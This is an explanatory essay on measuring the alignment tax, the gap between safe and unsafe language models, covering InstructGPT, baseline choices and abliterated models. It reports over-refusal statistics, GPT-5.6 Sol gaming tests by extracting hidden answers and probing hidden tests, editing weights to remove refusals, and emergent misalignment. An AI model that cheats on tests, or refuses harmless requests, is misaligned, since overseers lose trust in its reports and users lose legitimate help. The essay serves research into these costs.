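# Measuring the alignment tax: what safety costs compared with an unsafe model

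## The alignment tax as a difference between two models

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend without causing harm. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum about AI risk, points out that the word "tax" can mislead because the cost need not be money. It can also be extra developer time, extra computation or weaker performance. Some writers call it the "safety tax" or "safety cost".

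The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in an August 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use and reports that Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the talk as being about how "intent alignment", which means getting a system to try to do what its operator wants, fits into the wider effort to make AI go well. Christiano saw a possible tension between having such a system and having a competent one, and used "alignment tax" for the gap, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had already written about the development time that alignment adds, in a 2017 page listed as further reading in EA Forum's *alignment tax*.

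The size of the tax matters because developers can decline to pay it. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the model InstructGPT, makes this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have about equally capable models and one company's model gets worse at some task because of alignment, customers who care about that task can move to a competitor. In such a market, even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, although the products differed in other ways and Leike claims only a correlation. Even without competitors, developers have a reason to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay costs sales. According to LessWrong's summary, Christiano distinguished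 between finding companies and governments willing to pay the tax and doing technical work to reduce it.

### How a language model is made

Most measurements of the alignment tax concern language models. A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model used as the example here, has 175 billion parameters.

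Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and skill, but it only continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, as a web page of writing exercises might.

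Instruction tuning makes the base model behave more like an assistant. People write examples of good answers to requests, and the developer trains the model further on them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and other labelling, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, replaces written examples with judgements. For each prompt, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team then trained a separate program, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For every pair in which people preferred one answer to the other, training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

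log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

Here σ is a function that converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. Once the reward model predicts human choices well enough, it replaces the human judges. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's parameters towards answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, a language model trained too hard against it drifts towards answers that score well without being good. A penalty limits this drift by keeping the language model close to its instruction-tuned version.

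Refusal training uses the same tools (examples and feedback) to teach the model to decline harmful requests. It can easily go too far and make the model decline harmless requests as well, which is usually called over-refusal. Ouyang and colleagues foresaw this possibility before they had trained their model to refuse.

Developers can add safety measures at each of these stages, as well as before and after them. Before pretraining, a developer can filter the training text. In a 2021 experiment cited by Ouyang and colleagues, filtering produced a model that wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting text, a clear example of a small alignment tax. After release, a company can restrict what customers may build with the model, monitor for misuse and limit how fast anyone can generate text. Between pretraining and release, it is often hard to separate safety measures from ordinary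 product development, because largely the same examples and rankings make a model both safer and more useful.

### The general form

Every estimate of the tax, whatever its units, has the same form:

tax = V(unsafe model) − V(safe model)

V stands for whatever the developer values. If V is a test score, the tax is in points. If the cost is money or delay, V counts it as a negative, and the tax is the extra spending or the extra months. The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the two values are equal and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, V(safe model) is zero, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none at all. According to the entry, reality will probably fall in between, but the tax can also be negative, when the safe model does better than the unsafe one.

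The hard part of calculating the alignment tax is deciding what goes into the subtraction. A published figure depends on four such decisions, which its readers may not see.

Measuring the alignment tax requires choosing an unsafe model for comparison, because the developer normally releases only the safe one. The candidates range from the raw base model to a model that is identical to the safe one except that it lacks a single safety measure.

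V must also be defined, because after alignment a model can score lower on a translation test while its users like it better, and both results are correct measures of the alignment tax.

The formula also doesn't measure how much safer the model became. If safety work lowers a model's score by two points, the tax is two points whether that work halved the rate of harmful answers or left it unchanged. A low tax reported without a measure of safety can mean that the developer did very little to make the model safer.

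The alignment tax also depends on the period over which it is measured. A company pays once for software to collect feedback and uses it for years, whereas a loss of performance recurs with every answer the model gives. Leike warns that the losses will compound if AI systems do the alignment work for their successors and each generation loses more performance to alignment than the last.

### Three kinds of tax

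Leike divides the tax into three kinds, according to what the developer gives up.

An aligned model has a performance tax on a capability when it performs worse on that capability than the unaligned pretrained model. The tax is defined separately for each capability, so a model can have a tax on translation and none on summarising. Researchers have mostly measured the loss with standard tests, though Leike would rather express it as the extra computation the aligned model needs to recover the lost performance.

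A development tax is the effort or expense of aligning the model, including researcher time, computation and payment for human feedback. Much of it does not depend on the model's size. Leike estimates that improving the alignment of a model ten times larger or smaller than GPT-3 would have taken a similar amount of work, so the same effort is a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model. In practice the effort tends to grow too, because an expensive model justifies a bigger alignment team. It is also unclear which work to count. The work of the whole alignment research community could be part of the development tax on some future, far more capable system, but Leike would not count it for the models of the time.

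A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike credits the researcher Richard Ngo with framing this kind of tax. The stages described above run one after another, ending with human evaluation, and most need debugging and a second attempt.

Which of these matters most depends on what the model is for. In a competitive market it is performance. Leike ranks them differently for AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers. Suppose the research needed for a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget if the AI researchers bore no tax. A tax of 1,000% would add 10%, for a total of 11%, which a developer could plausibly afford. Delay is a bigger problem, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, the remaining option is to slow or pause AI progress, and that requires competitors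 to coordinate.

### InstructGPT, one model with several taxes

InstructGPT shows how these costs can differ within a single model. Its team reported, or later estimated, nearly every kind of cost for it, which is rare. OpenAI published it in 2022, built it from a 2020 model and scored it on the tests of that time, so its numbers do not describe current models.

The performance tax appeared when the team trained GPT-3 with human feedback and its scores fell on several public tests of language ability. To recover the lost performance, the team paired each update towards higher reward with an update on ordinary pretraining text, to help the model retain what it had learned before. This variant, PPO-ptx, is the one OpenAI called InstructGPT. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on four tests that run from 0 to 100, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

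| Test | GPT-3 | Feedback training only (PPO) | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | Remaining tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | −0.18 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic and counting | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 1.93 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 3.17 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | −2.9 |

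Feedback training alone lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and more than 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the loss, and on HellaSwag the tax turned negative. The measured tax also depends on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP and InstructGPT 15.23, a tax of more than 12 points, compared with about 2 in the table. Ouyang and colleagues list SQuADv2 among the tests where InstructGPT still lags behind GPT-3. It trails by 4.45 points without solved examples, but the two models are level when the prompt includes them.

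Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time of the feedback stage, so the team had in effect exchanged a performance tax for a development tax. Even so, the computation was small compared with pretraining. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The PPO-ptx training took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure, and instruction tuning took 4.9, a little over 0.1%.

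Computation was the cheap part of developing InstructGPT. Leike's pretty rough guess is that its total development cost was perhaps 5–20% of GPT-3's. This percentage and the one for computation can't be subtracted, because one is a share of GPT-3's entire development cost and the other a share of its computation. The gap is still informative, because the larger estimate includes the software for the feedback process, the hiring and management of labellers, and the researchers' own work, which a count of operations leaves out.

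The pipeline took OpenAI about nine months of calendar time for GPT-3. When Leike wrote his essay, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike does not expect this saving to last, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need other methods, such as AI assistance for human judges. The infrastructure for that was still under development.

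These losses came with a large gain. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode, so the size of the gain depends on the unsafe model used for comparison. Labellers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

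If V is user preference, the tax on InstructGPT was strongly negative. Preference was arguably the better measure for this product, because question answering and classification, the main tasks in the public tests, made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The safety gains from this spending were less impressive. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should be based on a supplied text (21% against 41%), and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. During training, the labellers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so the model mostly did as it was told. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered tips, including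 bribing an employee. When the prompt called for maximally biased language, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The low tax on InstructGPT therefore covers making a model follow instructions but not making it refuse harmful ones, because OpenAI had not trained it to refuse. Leike notes that the preference figures also leave out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which may carry a performance tax of their own, for example when a model refuses a legitimate request.

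## Which unsafe model to compare with

The alignment tax formula compares a safe model with the counterfactual unsafe model, which is the model the developer would have had without the safety measure. Usually nobody has built that model, so a study uses a real one as its baseline. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 shrank when the baseline was GPT-3 with a better prompt, although InstructGPT was the same. There are at least six ways to choose a baseline, and the same safe model can have a positive tax with one and a negative tax with another.

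### Six candidates

The simplest baseline is the base model, which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses in its definition of the performance tax. This comparison measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining, so it doesn't separate refusal training from the instruction tuning and human feedback that make a model useful. The result also depends on how well the tester prompts the base model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that human feedback raised a 52-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, but that a base model scored slightly higher than the model trained with human feedback when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

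A narrower choice is the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from just before the safety stage. It shows what that one stage did to the model's abilities, provided that safety training really was a separate stage. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use this baseline for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their tax on reasoning is:

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after it)

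Because the formula takes a maximum, the tax can never be negative. Their own safety method lowered the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by 0.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.5 points in a 14-billion-parameter one, so the formula gives taxes of 0.7 and 0. Counting gains as zero pushes the average tax up. A method with no real effect that scores a point worse in one run and a point better in the next would have an average tax of half a point. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably sacrifice", which assumes there is a loss when that needs to be measured.

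Studies do not always use the baseline in their own definition. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop from the pretrained model, but its experiments start from the Instruct versions of the openly released Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, which already follow instructions. Two further stages of safety training lowered the Qwen model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. The same training might well have counted as a gain if measured from the pretrained model, since pretrained models are poor at following instructions. The starting models were not especially unsafe either. Before this training, the Llama model scored 56.6 on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests on which fully trained versions came close to 100.

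A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so comparing the safe model with it measures the performance lost to harmlessness training alone. Bai and colleagues used the same feedback method to train helpful-only models and models trained to be both helpful and harmless. The models trained for both goals were still very helpful and far harder to provoke into harmful answers. Some companies have helpful-only or similar models for testing. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards. Outside researchers rarely have such a model and use stand-ins, such as the abliterated models in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which are released models whose weights have been edited to remove refusals.

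A helpful-only model costs less to build than a safe one, and a company would probably spend the difference. A fourth baseline, which captures this opportunity cost, is therefore a model with the same total budget as the safe one, but with the safety share spent on capability. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains that if a lab knows a more cost-effective way to raise capabilities than alignment work, then money spent on alignment is a tax, even when the alignment work also raises capabilities.

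Few researchers can afford to build this model, but Sun, Liu and colleagues define something close to it for a single step of training. Their method trains on safety problems and reasoning problems together, and the two may push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. They compare the joint step with one that uses only the reasoning problems:

per-step tax = reasoning score after the reasoning-only step − reasoning score after the joint step ≈ −η (s · r)

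Here s and r are the directions in which the safety and reasoning problems push the parameters, and η is the step size. The product s · r is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict, so a step carries a tax only when they conflict. The method removes the conflicting part of s before each step. The comparison is still not a true same-budget baseline, because the reasoning-only step doesn't use the computation saved by leaving out the safety problems.

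The same experiments show why the budget matters. Without the reasoning problems, the method left the 7-billion-parameter model 2.2 points below its starting score on a mathematics test and 9.6 points below on a coding test. With them, the model finished 0.3 points above its starting score in mathematics and 6.0 below in coding. Compared with the earlier checkpoint, safety training seems to reduce performance much less in the second case. But a developer could have done the extra reasoning training without any safety training and still gained the benefit.

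A competitor's model is the only baseline that customers can buy instead. It is a poor baseline for measuring the alignment tax, because companies also differ in data, computing power and skill, and the competitor has probably done safety work of its own. If a company with better engineers trains a safe model that outscores a rival's less safe one, its measured tax is negative, however much capability it gave up for safety.

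Sometimes the realistic alternative to a safe model is no model. If the unsafe version would break the law, or would cost more in lawsuits and lost customers than it earned, the company would not release it and V(unsafe model) is zero. The tax is then minus the value of the safe model. This baseline makes every safety measure look worthwhile, even wasteful ones, because any of them is better than having no product. For most purposes, a fairer comparison is the least safe model the company could still have released.

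The choice of unsafe model can greatly change the measured alignment tax. Suppose a company's safe model scores 70 on a test. Its base model scores 40, and the helpful-only model it trained along the way scores 72. If the company had spent its safety budget on capability, its model would have scored 74. A competitor's model scores 69.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Invented score | Tax on the safe model |
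|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The effect of all training after pretraining | 40 | −30 |
| Helpful-only model | The price of harmlessness | 72 | +2 |
| Same budget, spent on capability | What the company gave up | 74 | +4 |
| Competitor's model | The choice in front of a customer | 69 | −1 |

This company did safety training after helpfulness training, so the checkpoint before the safety stage is the helpful-only model and doesn't need a separate row. The tax relative to having no model can only be measured in money, because there is no test score to compare. All four figures in the table are correct. The first two differ by the 32 points that helpfulness training added, and the 2 points between +2 and +4 are what the safety budget would have added if spent elsewhere.

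### Researchers, developers and regulators

A researcher comparing techniques should start them all from the same checkpoint, ideally the one just before the safety stage. Using the same checkpoint matters more than which one it is, because the baseline score cancels out when one tax is subtracted from another. If technique A leaves a model at 70 and technique B leaves it at 68, A's tax is 2 points lower whether the baseline score is 72 or 40. If negative taxes are recorded as zero, however, the difference disappears with a baseline of 40, because both techniques then have a tax of zero.

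The same-budget model is the right comparison for a developer choosing a technique, because the developer will use any computation that a technique saves. Suppose two techniques make a model equally safe. The first leaves it with a capability score of 70 and uses almost no computation. The second leaves it at 71 but uses computation that would have added 3 points if spent on capability. The second technique looks better by a point if both are compared with the earlier checkpoint. But a developer with a fixed budget should choose the first and use the saved computation to reach 73.

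A regulator considering a new safety rule needs to know what companies would release without it. That is rarely a base model, and it usually isn't a helpful-only model, because companies do some safety work for their own reasons. A regulator who used a base model would conclude that the rule costs nothing, while one who used a helpful-only model would attribute to the rule costs that companies would have had anyway. If the regulator is deciding whether a particular dangerous model may be sold, the comparison is with not deploying it. In either case, the regulator also has to count harm to the public, which a company's V may leave out.

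### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that human-feedback training has a negative tax, like the −30 in the example. Its first premise is that aligned models outperform base models. The essay describes GPT-4 as both far more useful and far more aligned than GPT-4-base. The leading companies have all adopted human-feedback training, and the essay suggests that they did so to stay competitive, not out of concern about existential risk. The second premise, which the essay assumes more than it defends, is that the base model is the right comparison. If both premises hold, alignment makes models better, and even a company with no interest in safety would want it.

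The preferences for InstructGPT support the first premise well, but the second premise is much weaker. A company that cared nothing for safety would still train its models to follow instructions, because a raw base model is hard to sell. So without alignment in the narrower sense, the company would have had the helpful-only model, and the tax in the invented example is +2 instead of −30. A commenter on the essay applies this to human feedback. The commenter expects that a model would gain some capability, rather than lose any, if raters considered only helpfulness, since users already complain about refusals.

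Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgements of helpfulness, it did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harmlessness, so it tended to score the harmful answer higher. A reward model trained only on harmlessness likewise did much worse than chance on helpfulness. Training on a mixture of both worked, and it worked better with larger reward models, but a company that gave up harmlessness would not need the mixture.

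The essay's reply to the commenter separates techniques that can serve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer uses them, from techniques that inherently improve both. It puts human-feedback training in the second group because GPT-4 differs from GPT-4-base in far more than whether it uses rude words.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under that definition, as under Christiano's intent alignment, following instructions is part of alignment. Leaving instruction-following out of the measurement because companies are happy to do it would bias the tax upwards by counting only the unpopular parts of alignment.

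The point about the word is fair, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. No developer wants to skip helpfulness training, but some might want to skip refusal training, and the combined total of −30 doesn't show whether they would gain by doing so. A company in the example that judged alignment by this total could improve its figure from −30 to −32 by dropping harmlessness training.

The base model is a reasonable baseline for the historical question of how much alignment research has contributed to useful AI. Researchers worked on human feedback partly for alignment, and companies then found that it made better products. How much credit alignment research deserves depends on how soon companies would have found something similar on their own, which no benchmark can measure.

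Another commenter doubts that a negative tax on present models is good news, even if it is real. Alignment work could make today's AI more useful on average while a safe version of a far more powerful future system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay accepts this. It also accepts that when a technique improves both safety and capability, developers still have to choose between a little more of one and a little more of the other.

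### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

Part of the optimism about negative taxes comes from two Anthropic papers, and in both the result depended on the size of the model. Askell and colleagues tested a very mild form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt placed before each task that contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The baseline was the same model without the prompt, an unusually clean comparison. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

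The pattern did not hold on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered scores there slightly at every model size, with no significant trend. Changing the test's formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did. The prompt also contained no examples of refusing a harmful request, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

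Bai and colleagues then used full human-feedback training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaged the results over seven tests, including general knowledge and common sense. The training lowered small models' scores. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their raw counterparts when the prompt had no solved examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues described the answer to whether alignment training compromises large models' capabilities as "an almost-categorical no".

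Bai and colleagues caution that they collected their feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones. A larger problem is that they compared their models with raw language models, so the gains include the benefits of learning to follow instructions, which may well grow with model size. One of their experiments comes closer to measuring how much helpfulness is lost by training for harmlessness. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% at 52 billion. This is evidence that larger models lose less, but it applies to the reward model that judges answers, not the assistant that writes them.

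Later experiments that start from the checkpoint before the safety stage show no steady decline. The table gives the points lost with three safety methods at three sizes each. The STAR-1 figures are averages over five tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, who used the method for comparison. The other two rows, for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, give losses on IFEval from Sun, Zhang and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

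| Safety method | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (0.5, 3 and 7 billion) | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Direct preference optimisation (0.5, 3 and 7 billion) | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The last two rows describe the same three models on the same test, but the tax shrinks with model size under only one of the two methods. Points also understate the losses of small models, which start with lower scores. The smallest model in the second row started at 22.6, so it lost almost a quarter of its score when it fell 5.4 points.

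Studies of over-refusal are no more consistent. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training two models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. After training, the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 14–22% to 90–94% in a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model did worse, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

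*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "safety tax" as how much more often it refuses sensitive survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa than harmless ones. This measure compares two sets of questions and involves no unsafe model. Across 17 aligned models of known size, the tax had no significant relationship with size (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). The training recipe did matter. One 32-billion-parameter model refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after direct preference optimisation and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

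Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviewed the evidence on model size and noted that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes from one model family. Canale then fixed a safety target and measured how much corrective training a model needed to reach it, rather than fixing the safety training and measuring the lost capability. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. This holds one form of the performance tax near zero and measures part of the development tax.

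Canale fitted the computation needed to correct a model to a power of its size, N^α, across Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated dispositions, such as a wish for power. Doubling the model's size therefore leaves the computation for correcting false answers about the same and raises it by about 40% for stated dispositions. If the training budget grows in proportion to size, both corrections take up a shrinking share of it. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, α was 0.89 and the result was inconclusive. The slopes for false answers and stated dispositions rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, so their share of the budget may not keep shrinking in still larger models, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced ones.

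*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) uses "alignment tax" in yet another sense. Across 63 base models from 16 families, reasoning and truthfulness scores tended to move in opposite directions among small models and together among large ones, and the size at which this changed depended on the training recipe. These are differences between base models, so they don't show what any one of them would lose by being made safe.

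### When the unsafe model cheats

All of these comparisons assume that the baseline's score reflects useful ability. An unsafe model may have learned to exploit flaws in the tests. If safety training stops it from doing so, its score falls even though it has lost no useful ability.

Cheating can have a very large effect on a score, as METR found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same testing software.

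METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure and gave 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of what the model could do. If a model like this were the baseline, the scoring rule could easily affect the measured alignment tax more than the safety measure does.

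The invented example can show what happens to the subtraction. Suppose the helpful-only model earned 5 of its 72 points by cheating, while the safe model earned all of its 70 honestly. The measured tax is +2. If the tester counts the cheating as failure, the baseline falls to 67 and the tax becomes −3. But that correction may go too far, because a model that takes a shortcut could sometimes have done the task properly. If the helpful-only model could have solved 3 of those 5 points' worth of tasks honestly, its real score is 70 and the tax is zero. In general:

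real tax = measured tax − unearned points of the baseline + unearned points of the safe model

Unearned points are those that a model got by cheating and could not have got honestly. The last term is included because safe models can cheat too, which makes the measured tax too low. To estimate these terms, a tester has to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, not just reclassify the results. Even then, points from undetected cheating stay in the score. METR believes that the prompts in its testing software can influence how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could measure different taxes for the same pair of models.

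Whether the points a model loses by not cheating are a real loss depends on V. If V is the score itself, as it might be for a company that advertises its benchmark results, the full 2 points are a real loss. But a customer who wants working software gains nothing from code that passes its tests because the model found the answers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, cheating should distort the comparison less when the baseline is one of those models than when a study compares a new safe model with an older one.

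## Stand-ins for an unsafe model that does not exist

Outsiders can't recreate the unsafe version of a released model by repeating the company's training without the safety part, because companies rarely publish their safety data. Yoon, Park and Ritter make this point in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), the main paper discussed in this section. Any difference between the two training recipes other than the safety part would distort the comparison.

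Some developers choose to leave out safety training. The developers of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, removed the built-in alignment from their training data and found that this "boosted performance", according to *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025). They also warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text. Such cases are rare, so researchers normally have to build a stand-in. They can edit a safe model to remove its refusals, or train two new models that differ only in their safety data. A company can also make a helpful-only version of its own model.

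### Editing out refusal

Refusal in a released safe model depends largely on one recognisable pattern of internal activity. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. This edit is attractive for measurement because it needs no new training data. Retraining the model to stop refusing would require new examples, which could change its answers in other ways.

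But editing also damages other abilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares four reasoning models before and after the edit on hard math, science and general reasoning tests. With two exceptions, the edited models did worse, typically by 5–30% of the original score. This damage lowers the baseline and therefore the measured tax. In the invented example above, the helpful-only model scored 72 and the safe model 70, a tax of +2. If a researcher had only an edited model that scored 10% lower than the helpful-only one, the baseline would be about 65 and the tax would appear to be −5.

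The size of the damage depends on who edits the model and how. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, two tools edited the same model, and the resulting versions scored 52% and 72% on a mathematics test. For the same safe model, a study that used the first version as its baseline could report a tax 20 points lower than a study that used the second.

Editing can also leave some refusal behind. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models with their predecessors under two editing methods. With one method, the newer model kept more refusal in four of five pairs, but the difference was large only in the OLMo pair. With the other, the newer Gemma model kept less than its predecessor, and some results changed when the experimenters repeated a run. The amount of refusal left therefore depends on both the model and the method. A baseline that still refuses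 some harmless requests makes the safe model look better.

Even a model that no longer refuses may not answer freely. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes an edited Qwen model that had stopped refusing questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government but often gave strongly pro-government answers, especially in Chinese. Another Qwen derivative, which its makers present as helpful-only, still refused some of these questions. Some existing helpful-only models also expressed regret after harmful answers or endorsed users' delusions, and some showed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. A model that had never had safety training would not necessarily have these faults.

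### A cost measured in preferences

Yoon and colleagues chose edited models as their baseline because base models often fail to hold a coherent conversation and companies withhold their helpful-only models. Some people fine-tune an edited model to repair the damage from editing, but Yoon and colleagues did not, because the repair data would affect the comparison.

They wanted to know whether safety training costs users of some languages more than others. Their safety cost covers only harmless questions, where a helpful answer is also a safe one, and it is defined for each language L:

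cost(L) = P(the unaligned model's answer is more helpful than the aligned model's | L)

The questions had to be harmless but look sensitive, because ordinary questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each of three tests of over-refusal: XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and OR-Bench-Hard contains the questions closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers had GPT-4o translate the prompts from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which gave 1,800 prompts across the six languages. They put these to the released and edited versions of four models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B.

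GPT-5-mini then judged each of the 7,200 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. It was told to consider only how informative and useful an answer was and to give no credit for refusing. It could call either answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie.

A model with no safety cost would not get the score of zero that the formula suggests, because of how the verdicts are scored. Yoon and colleagues converted the verdicts into numbers using the weights of Arena-Hard, an automated test of chatbots. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of that test, gives the weights as three wins for a strong preference, one for a slight preference and half a win for a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which Yoon and colleagues cite for their method, also counts a strong preference as three wins and a tie as half a win.

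Suppose the judge's ten verdicts are six ties, three slight preferences for the unaligned model and one strong preference for the aligned one. A tie counts as half a win for each model, a slight preference as one win and a strong preference as three. Each model therefore gets six of the 12 wins, and the cost is 50%. Applied literally, the formula would give a cost of 30%, because the unaligned model's answer was better in only three of the ten cases. The two models' shares always add up to 100%, so a cost of 50% means the judge had no net preference. A cost above 50% is a positive tax, and one below it is a negative tax.

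To check the judge, Yoon and colleagues asked three volunteers, native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, to compare about 100 pairs each without seeing its verdicts. The volunteers agreed with the judge on about 77% of the 292 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.63 and 0.66 in each language. Of the 67 disagreements, 47 were about whether a difference was big enough to count as a win, and the volunteer and the judge preferred opposite answers in only 20. This is reasonable support for the judge, although each of these languages had only one volunteer, and Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai had none. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, gave win rates within 2.5 points of GPT-5-mini's on a subset of the pairs.

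### What the edited baselines did to the results

The main finding is that safety training imposed a higher alignment tax on users of other languages than on English speakers. The table shows each model's alignment tax in English, averaged over the three tests, and how much higher the tax was on average in the other five languages. It also shows how the edit changed each model. The unsafe answers are responses to a separate set of harmful prompts in English, and the general score is the average of five multilingual tests of ordinary ability.

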